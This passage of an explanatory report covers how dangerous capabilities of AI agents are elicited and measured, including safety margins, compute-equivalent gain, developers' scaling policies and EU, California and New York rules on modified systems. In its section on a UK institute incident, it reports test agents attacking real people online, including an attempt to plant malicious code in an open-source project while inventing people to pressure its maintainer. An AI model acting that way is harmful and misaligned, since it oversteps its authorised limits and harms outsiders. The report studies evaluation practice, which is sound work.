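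If an agent never calls a tool, the tool may have been unnecessary, or the agent may have ignored it. METR gives the example of an agent that has a browser but keeps fetching web pages through the command line. METR also lists faults outside the model, such as a test environment that is more restrictive than intended, or a queue so slow that whatever the agent was working with expires before it can continue.

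The grader's part of the log matters because a low score may have nothing to do with the components. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks, and an overly strict marking rule that lowered Opus 4.5's score by 17% on another. In their own study of an airline customer-service benchmark, errors and ambiguities in the tasks had hidden nearly half of what the leading agents could do, measured by whether an agent succeeded on all five attempts.

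After reading the logs, the evaluators repair what they can and rerun a few tasks. If the agent used a working search tool sensibly and its score did not change, that is evidence that search has no effect on these tasks. If every search returned an error, the evaluators have not tested search, and the record should list it as excluded.

How many logs an evaluator needs to read depends on the conclusion. One confirmed example is enough to show that a tool was broken, but an evaluator who concludes that no tool was broken could be wrong because of a log they haven't read. METR asks evaluators to read every final run in which the agent fell short of the best possible score and to write down why. Nobody can do this unaided for thousands of long runs, so evaluators now use software for part of the work. For example, AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an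 agent's work and decide which parts need a closer look.

Even perfect reading won't reveal a missing component that neither the agent nor the evaluators thought of.

### Replaying real use

Evaluators who test the product as shipped still have to guess how people will use it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a way to reduce this guesswork. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes identifying details, deletes the older model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. It then searches the new replies for unwanted behaviour to estimate how often such behaviour will occur after release, and it can later compare the estimate with the actual rate.

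OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about tools. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the estimate might be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered its predictions before release, which makes those results more convincing than the retrospective ones.

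The method also makes a test harder to recognise. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests, the model labelled 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones and almost all of the conventional evaluations as tests.

Agent runs were harder to replay because one run can depend on hundreds of tool calls, on files that have since changed and on websites that have since moved. Repeating those calls on live systems could also be dangerous. OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay 120,000 runs in which its own employees had used coding agents based on GPT-5.4. A second language model simulated the tools' responses.

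At first the imitation was poor. Another program, given the task of telling simulated runs from real ones, mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the imitating model the end of the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to some services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4 itself, and the rates of misbehaviour matched the real ones "just about, within error bars".

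This is good evidence about a product, but weak evidence about whether a model can do something dangerous. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind the method by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, estimates how often unwanted behaviour occurs. A claim that a model cannot do something concerns the most that anybody can get the model to do. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, and a skilled attacker's conversations might well be rarer than that.

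The old conversations were also recorded with the old components, so none of them include a tool that the company will launch next month. OpenAI acknowledges that past traffic may be a poor guide after a new tool release or a major change to the product. Its tool imitation has a similar limit, because it became convincing when the imitating model could consult records of real calls, and an untried tool, such as a laboratory robot, has no such records.

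### The price of testing more

Richer configurations cost more to run, and AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). AISI's free tool, optstop, can reduce the cost by continuing tests where the result is uncertain and stopping them where it is already precise enough. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts easy tests and weak elicitation for early models, provided the developer is doing the full evaluation well by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. That condition is hard to meet because the developer has to use the weak tests to judge how close the threshold is.

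A configuration can also be too generous. If evaluators give the agent stolen passwords, expert notes and unlimited computing, almost any model will look dangerous, and the result won't help decide which models need restrictions. METR explicitly tries to avoid being overly conservative in its example protocol for this kind of reason. Naming an actor and a budget also helps, because anyone who wants to add a component has to explain how the actor would get it.

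Models are also harder to compare when different teams each build the best scaffold they can for a different model, because the difference in scores partly reflects the teams' skill. The simplest remedy is to test each model with both a standard scaffold and its strongest one, and publish both scores. Readers can compare models using the standard scores, and the gap between a model's two scores shows roughly how much capability is missed with the standard scaffold.

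Testing with more components is also more dangerous, because the tools, permissions and network access that make a test resemble a real attack give the agent ways to do real damage.

### The UK institute's incident

In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two simulated networks for hacking tests and ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. It gave the agents open internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes both choices as common practice in such evaluations, and both follow the usual advice on elicitation.

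On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour, staff had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. They found that agents in ten of the 122 runs had taken 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in one run.

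In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to put pressure on the volunteer who maintained it. A human reviewer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

The agents used access that AISI had given them and did not break out of the test environment. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended limits. This explains only part of the behaviour, because other agents did the same with correct instructions. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and had not told the agents to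 leave outsiders alone.

An instruction might not have been enough. In October, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reported that the rate of attacks did not fall when researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person.

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI had made three changes and could resume most of its testing. AISI had tightened control of internet access, added monitoring during runs, and reconsidered how it designs the tests and their environments. These tests used to have internet access by default, but evaluators must now justify it for each one.

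Governments have since issued broader advice. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for American organisations that train or test highly capable agents. One is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent after an incident. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It also recommends using credentials that expire quickly, rehearsing an emergency shutdown, and not relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards.

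Evaluators choosing components should therefore consider both whether each one raises the score and how the agent could use it to harm people outside the test. If the possible harm is worrying, a simulated version of the component may be enough. AISI has since used simulations to study the same kind of attack, this time without putting outsiders at risk, and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted it more often than earlier OpenAI models did. For other tests, limiting the agent to a short list of permitted sites may be enough.

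The record of exclusions should include each such restriction and the reason for it. These restrictions also affect comparisons over time. AISI's agents had open internet access in July and more limited access from October, so if a later model scores lower on the same hacking tasks, the tighter controls could be part of the reason.

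## Safety margins and the timing of new tests

Evaluators can test a component that is switched off and imitate some that are missing, but they cannot test one that nobody has invented. They can allow for such components by leaving a safety margin between the capability they measured and the level they regard as dangerous, and by testing again before later improvements use up that margin. The margin has to be wider when tests are further apart.

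Percentage points are a poor unit for a safety margin, because five points on one test can represent a far bigger improvement than five points on another.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues use training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, as a common unit, because more of it tends to improve models at a wide range of tasks. The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to bring the same improvement. Finding it takes four steps:

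1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Each model should get the best score its compute allows, since a badly trained baseline would distort the ratio.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and ran no experiments themselves. Often they could establish only that a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, which gives a lower bound on the gain from the enhancement. Toolformer, for example, is a model of about 6 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights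 and took about 20 times as much compute to train. Toolformer's gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

In other cases they assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If k times as much compute adds d points and the enhancement adds e points, then:

compute-equivalent gain = k^(e/d)

One such enhancement was a program that checked each step of a mathematical solution, whereas an earlier checker had learned only from final answers. The new checker added 8 points. Training with 200 times the compute added 20 points, so the checker's gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

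The table gives an example of each of the five kinds of enhancement in the paper.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost (share of training compute) | Running cost (multiple of original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Having the model reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
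| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 |
| Choosing between solutions | A second model rates 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Better training data | A small model learns from a larger one's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements the paper studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The paper estimates that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so these shares would be $500,000 and $5,000. Many more people can afford $5,000 than $500,000, although these figures exclude the labour of developing the enhancement.

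The individual estimates are shaky, partly because the formula gives a larger gain as d gets smaller. An enormous figure may mean only that extra training compute barely helps on that test. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 400 for LATS on one question-answering test, but they call the estimate very uncertain. They calculated it from a 39-point improvement and a single comparison in which ten times the compute added 15 points. If that comparison had shown 20 points, the estimate would have been about 89. For many agents the measure is meaningless, since no amount of training would let a bare language model run code or browse the web.

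The gains are also narrow. Toolformer had a translation tool but did not translate significantly better. Adding retrieval to a finished model was worth a factor of 43 for predicting Wikipedia text and almost nothing on two other tests. Researchers may also choose tests that favor their own methods. In two cases, the models compared differed in design or training data as well as in compute.

Finally, the models are old, and most of them were small. A current model has usually learned to reason step by step and call tools before anyone evaluates it, so a developer cannot add those gains a second time. When Davidson and colleagues repeated their step-by-step estimate with data from more recent models, the gains were smaller. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, a 2026 paper on machine-learning tasks, finds that adding planners, search procedures or teams of agents to a capable coding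 agent gives "a poor and often negative return". The paper suggests this is because developers now train models inside an agent loop. If so, more of the future improvements will come from further training and fewer from hand-built scaffolds.

The 2023 figures are therefore best read as evidence that a cheap addition can raise capability as much as a much larger training run, not as an estimate of how much the next addition will raise it.

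### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a developer clears a model only if a model with B times as much training compute would still be below the danger level. B is the margin. Suppose also that new components add a factor of g every year. After t years they have added g^t, and the margin runs out when g^t equals B. Solving for t, with ln as the natural logarithm:

t = ln B / ln g

With a sixfold margin and a threefold yearly gain, t is 1.79 / 1.10, or about 1.6 years.

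| Margin | Components add a factor of 2 a year | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 1.6 years | 0.8 years |
| 20 | 4.3 years | 2.7 years | 1.3 years |

A much wider safety margin adds little time when gains are fast. At a threefold yearly gain, raising the margin from 6 to 20 adds only 1.1 years.

The threefold figure is an illustration. Davidson and colleagues list the rate at which enhancements improve as a subject for future research, partly because knowing it would help developers set margins. To give some sense of scale in a different unit, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task the best models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. At that pace, a sixfold margin in task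 length would last about nine months. But this trend includes new models as well as new components, so a released model that only gains components should improve more slowly.

The calculation holds only if the gains arrive smoothly, and they may not. A single twentyfold enhancement exceeds a sixfold margin as soon as someone adds it, at least in its own domain. A developer could also see no gain for years on a task that no new tool helps with.

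The estimate of how long a margin lasts also holds only if gains multiply, so that a twofold and a threefold gain together make a sixfold gain. Davidson and colleagues suspect that enhancements for the same task bring diminishing returns, which would make the margin last longer. Components that depend on each other, such as repeated attempts and a tool that checks answers, can make it run out sooner. A gain measured on a small model may be wrong for a large one, because larger models often benefit more.

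The last condition is that the original test already included everything available on the day. If weak elicitation missed a factor of m, part of the margin has gone before the clock starts:

t = ln(B/m) / ln g

If an evaluation misses a factor of 2, the sixfold margin lasts one year instead of 1.6 years. Missing a factor of 6 or more leaves no margin.

### Anthropic's rules since 2023

Anthropic adopted a fixed safety margin and later dropped it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary set of rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the early rules included a sixfold buffer, tests every three months, and the use of 1% of compute for elicitation.

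In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed these rules. Its latest round of tests had finished three days late. Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and it said it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. It had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead.

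The missing elicitation could have mattered, though the late tests hardly do. On some tests of older models, step-by-step reasoning alone had a compute-equivalent gain above 9, which is more than the whole buffer. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low, and it may well have been right, given the smaller gains in newer models. It also thought that the imprecise buffer posed minimal risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. By August 2026 it was less sure that they would. The analysis of misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

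The October 2024 version dropped the sixfold figure and lengthened the interval. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the replacement in detail. A model needed a full assessment if either of two things had happened since the last one:

- Its effective compute had grown by a factor of four. Effective compute combines raw computing power with better training methods, and works much like compute-equivalent gain.
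- Six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

The second trigger was measured in calendar time because Anthropic had no good way to measure how much such methods added. The assessment had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Evaluators also made informal forecasts of how far scores would rise before the next round. They left a safety margin, whose size the policy did not specify, in case customers fine-tuned the model or someone stole it.

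A new model could set off neither trigger if it arrived just under six months after the last assessment with just under four times the effective compute. If components add a factor of 3 a year, they add a factor of about 1.7 in six months. The combined rise could then reach 4 × 1.7, or nearly 7, which is more than the buffer Anthropic had dropped. A company officer could order an assessment at any time, so this gap may not have mattered in practice.

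Anthropic (2026) replaced this system in February with version 3.0 of the policy. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) still gave the same interval between risk reports.

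No clause in version 3.4 specifically covers a released model that only gains tools. The older policy came closer to doing so, because its six-month trigger applied to "new or existing" models. Under the current policy, the next regular report must cover every publicly deployed model, including one with a new browser. But each report has a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic added a browser the day after the cutoff, the first report to cover it could be about seven months away. The rule on separate analyses might apply sooner if Anthropic treated the upgraded product as a newly deployed model, but the wording doesn't settle whether it is one.

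The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy research group GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delay in certain circumstances, such as when the company has a clear lead over its competitors. Otherwise, it separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. A safety margin gives less protection if the company doesn't have to take any particular action when a model enters it.

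The newer policy allows Anthropic to act on a forecast. One of its thresholds applies when the company observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because AI is automating the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Anthropic therefore acted before the evidence was complete, as a safety margin is meant to allow, but it did so without a numerical margin.

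### When a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

OpenAI's system cards describe their capability test results as a lower bound, because different prompts, longer runs or another scaffold could bring out more capability. METR takes the same view of its own measurements. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of engineers' time tuning scaffolds for two of its models and still treated the results as lower bounds.

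If a score is a lower bound, it can place a model above a threshold but cannot place it below without some further assumption. The margin is that assumption. Let L be the measured capability and T the dangerous level, both in effective compute:

- If L is at least T, the model is over the threshold.
- If L × B is less than T, the developer treats the model as under it.
- In between, the developer cannot rule the capability out.

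With a sixfold margin, a model measured at a quarter of the dangerous level falls in between, since 6 × ¼ is 1.5.

OpenAI has treated a model as over a threshold when it could not show that the model was far enough below it, as with ChatGPT agent's precautionary High rating in biology. Anthropic adopted the same rule in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In such cases, it would add the stronger safeguards and check that the model had not also reached the next threshold. It warned that there might be "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to the threshold but it still could not rule out the risk.

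Under this rule, uncertainty counts against the developer, who can reduce it by testing better. Without the rule, a developer that does little elicitation gets a lower score and fewer obligations. Someone still has to decide what counts as ruling a capability out, and in both companies' policies that person works for the developer.

### Forecasting better elicitation

A forecast could in principle replace part of the guesswork in a margin. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to predict how well the best agents would do with weak and with strong elicitation. They compared six methods, and for agents they used one that works in two stages:

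rating = a × release date + b

score = σ(c × rating + d)

The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, and a to d are numbers fitted to past results. On six tests that mostly involve answering questions, the method's typical error for the leading models was about 9.5 percentage points. The method had no comparable check on agent tasks.

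The weak-elicitation results came from running 17 models in one simple scaffold, which had a command line, a Python tool and a file editor and stopped each run after 50 messages. The strong-elicitation results added the best scores from public leaderboards. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

| Forecast for January 2026 | Weak elicitation | Strong elicitation |
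|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% |

Pimpale and colleagues thought the gap on Cybench was smaller because people had put less work into eliciting good performance there. A small gap between weak and strong elicitation may therefore mean only that little work has gone into elicitation so far.

Guo and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, allow a rough check of the programming forecast. The model scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, 23 points above the forecast for weak elicitation, and 77.6% in the richer OpenHands, 9 points below the forecast for strong elicitation. The forecasters had expected a gap of 33 points between the two kinds of elicitation, but the scores in these two scaffolds differed by 0.8 points.

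The comparison is imperfect because mini-SWE-agent isn't the scaffold Pimpale and colleagues used, and another public system may have beaten OpenHands. Still, an evaluator who trusted the lower forecast would have badly underestimated what a simple agent could do. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it did not account for models that use more compute while answering. Developers had also begun training models to work as agents, which would help most in a simple scaffold. The forecast depended on the advantage of a good scaffold staying fairly stable, but for this kind of work that advantage mostly disappeared within a year.

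### Guesswork and false alarms

Safety margins can be criticized as guesses, and both Anthropic's experience and the failed forecast of the scaffold gap support that criticism. A precise-looking number can also do harm. Anthropic says the three-month schedule made its teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

But leaving no margin is also a guess, because it assumes that later components will add no capability. The gains from search, tools and scaffolds make that assumption a poor one for many tasks. A stated number also lets people find out when a developer has missed it. Anthropic's policy had named a sixfold buffer, so the company's 2024 review could report that some tests did not establish one.

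Vague promises are harder to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gave one company 25% for its treatment of later enhancements. The company had said that its assessments account for uncertainty about these enhancements, but it did not explain how or give the size of its buffer. The company scored 0% for evaluation frequency because its policy did not tie the timing of tests to growth in effective compute. In both cases, a rough figure with reasons would have been more useful.

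Evaluators can also make the guess less arbitrary by measuring past gains. They can take a model they tested a year ago, run the same tests with the best components available today, and compare the scores. The weights are the same, so the difference comes from the components. Last year's gain may be a poor guide to next year's, but unlike a figure from Toolformer, it is recent and concerns the right tasks.

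A more practical objection is that a wide enough margin makes every model count as dangerous. If each new model has four times the effective compute of the last, then with a sixfold margin, models count as dangerous about 1.3 generations before they reach the dangerous level. With a twentyfold margin, this happens 2.2 generations early, and with a 400-fold margin, which would match the doubtful LATS estimate, it happens 4.3 generations early. Developers would then spend money on safeguards for models that don't need them, and could no longer tell which models do.

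This is a good argument against applying the largest gain on record to every domain, but a much weaker one against setting a separate margin for each, since most large gains are confined to particular tasks. Developers can also respond with something milder than withholding the model. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could respond to a model just below a threshold by limiting further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

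The size of the margin should also depend on what the developer can do after release. Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer may need a smaller margin if it monitors how people use the model and can respond, for example by restricting a feature or limiting how often people can use it. A developer that has published the weights can do neither. A model with published weights can therefore need a wider margin than a model with the same score whose weights are private.

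### Deciding when to test again

Testing on a fixed schedule catches small improvements that add up but wouldn't individually justify a new test, though it is slow to catch a large one. Tests triggered by events, such as the launch of a new tool, catch large improvements sooner but can miss the buildup of small ones. It is sensible to use both, and to run a new test at the scheduled date or after a triggering event, whichever comes first. The law may impose additional triggers.

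The developer's record of excluded components already lists many of the events to watch for, because each reason for leaving a component out can stop being true. For instance, the coding-assistant company described earlier should test again before it starts selling fine-tuning. Falling prices can also make a new test necessary, even when the product stays the same.

Evaluators can retest a system without repeating every test. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for a preliminary check of whether a model had become notably more capable, and a full assessment only if it had. An evaluator could do the same for a new component by first screening it on a few practice tasks. The full assessment has to follow quickly to be of much use, and Anthropic aimed to finish it within about a month.

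A trigger for new tests has to use a measure that can detect the relevant change. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, and notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Pretraining loss also stays the same when someone gives the finished model a browser, a memory or a better scaffold, so a limit based on it would need a separate trigger for new components.

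## What the law counts as a changed system

A law that requires developers to retest a model must define the model and specify which changes matter. Most rules so far focus on the model's weights and apply based on training compute, so adding a browser or a better scaffold may not count as a change. The main exception is a European code of practice, which takes a change's effects into account.

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. A developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, tests it with a simple scaffold and no document store, and releases it in Europe, California and New York. Somebody then makes one of three changes:

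- They connect a document store with thousands of specialist papers.
- They replace the scaffold with one that retries failed steps and uses subagents.
- They fine-tune the model with 2 × 10^24 operations, or 1% of the original training compute.

The legal answer often depends on whether that somebody is the developer or another company.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on "providers", the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and place them on the market. It adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to comply some other way.

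The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models and explicitly excludes AI systems, which on its own would leave out document stores and scaffolds. But signatories also agree that an assessment should cover, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system's architecture, the other software a model may become part of, and the computing power available when it runs. The glossary treats "versions with access to different tools" as versions of one model, so an assessment has to consider the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use.

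The chapter requires state-of-the-art elicitation and suggests fine-tuning the model and adjusting its scaffold, tools and inference budget. At a minimum, evaluators must match the elicitation ability of the attackers in the risk scenario and the scaffolds and tools that the model is likely to have in use. They judge what is likely from the integrations that the developer plans or is considering, and from those already used with similar models if the developer knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

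The hypothetical developer may have failed to meet this standard before anyone changed the system. If rival models were already being used with document stores and elaborate scaffolds, a test with neither didn't match the expected use.

Signatories must also leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", though the European Commission's Code doesn't say how large the margin should be. In a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, they must explain why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning no longer hold. A record of excluded components, with the reason for each exclusion, would supply much of the information needed to describe those conditions.

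A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's explanation. Examples include further training, additional tools, more inference compute, and a material change in how AI systems use the model. Better evaluation methods can also be a reason to update, even if the model and its components stay the same. If the developer deliberately makes such a change, it must finish a full assessment before offering the changed version to customers, although it can reuse the parts of the old assessment that still hold. All three invented changes could trigger this duty.

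The word "materially" leaves the developer much discretion. A developer must test a document store, at least briefly, to know whether it adds a material capability. The Code partly deals with this by requiring lighter tests at set points, which the developer may define by time, training compute, inference compute or the model's access to tools, among other things. For its most capable models, a developer must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if, for example, the model's capabilities and tools have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

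The Code also reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The newer model must score no higher than the older one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The developer must also not know of any difference in tools or other characteristics that could materially raise the risk. This second condition guards against cases where the newer model scores no higher on the benchmarks but outperforms the older one once users add search.

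The model provisions have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the provisions with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal questions to providers on 24 August. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

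### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Code binds the companies that sign it, but another company may change the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when that company takes on a provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

If the original developer trains its model further, before or after release, the Commission regards the result as the same model. The developer cannot escape its duties by renaming a fine-tuned version, and it must keep assessing risk throughout the model's lifetime.

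A different company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission uses a compute ratio:

modification compute ÷ original training compute > 1/3

In the invented case the ratio is 0.01, so a company that fine-tunes the model would normally not become a provider unless it used about 33 times as much compute. The document store and the scaffold involve no training, so their ratio is zero.

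If the modifier does not know the compute used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The invented fine-tune is still below this threshold. But if the developer had trained the model with 4 × 10^26 operations, a 1% fine-tune would use 4 × 10^24 and exceed it. A company could therefore become a provider only because it had no figure for the original training compute.

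The Commission chose a ratio because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would treat models of different sizes unequally. It also didn't want every company that adapts a model to take on a provider's duties. This is a fair concern, since a small firm that trains a model on its customer emails can hardly assess whether the model could help make a weapon. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently exceed a third and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

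It justifies the threshold partly by assuming that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This suggests that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, and the Code supports that reading by requiring safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking the release strategy into account. In principle, then, the developer's first assessment should cover a 1% fine-tune by an outsider, but nobody has to assess the particular model that results.

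The rule is harder to apply when several parties modify a model in turn. Suppose one company fine-tunes a model using 30% of the original training compute, and a second company then fine-tunes the result using the same amount. On a plain reading, neither company exceeds the one-third threshold, although together they have added 60%.

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or border control. These rules do apply to whole systems, but a system counts as high-risk because of its intended use, so adding a store of documents on weapons to a research assistant would not by itself bring it under them. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an amending law, applicable since July, postponed the rules to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Systems already in use by then generally come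 under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

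Adding up the compute in this way stops a developer from avoiding the law by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. It also means a small fine-tune can bring a model under the law. A developer that trained a model with 9.95 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned it with another 1% would reach about 1.005 × 10^26. Adding a scaffold would never have this effect, however much it improved the model.

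For a model that is already covered, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, the report summarises the developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, and the developer may remove trade secrets.

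SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to report. The law sets no compute ratio or other measure of "substantially modified", so the developer in the invented case could count new tools and scaffolds, or only changes to the weights. Because the developer has to follow the framework it publishes, a clear definition would bind it, but a narrow one would leave it with less to report.

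The duty is also mainly to disclose. The developer summarises whatever assessments its own framework called for, and SB 53 does not prescribe a test for the modified model. ZwillGen, a law firm, defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers have lighter duties, and fine-tuning somebody else's model with 1% of the compute does not make a customer a frontier developer.

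Goodwin points out that the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from publicly accessible information. If the document store contains only public papers, the developer might argue that answers drawn from it add no risk the law covers. That argument, like a similar one O'Brien and colleagues make about search tools, is less convincing when finding the answer depends mostly on the agent.

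New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version covers the same models as California's.

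The two laws still differ. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's law will probably treat the three invented changes much as California's does. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so the department might be able to clarify which modifications matter without a new law.

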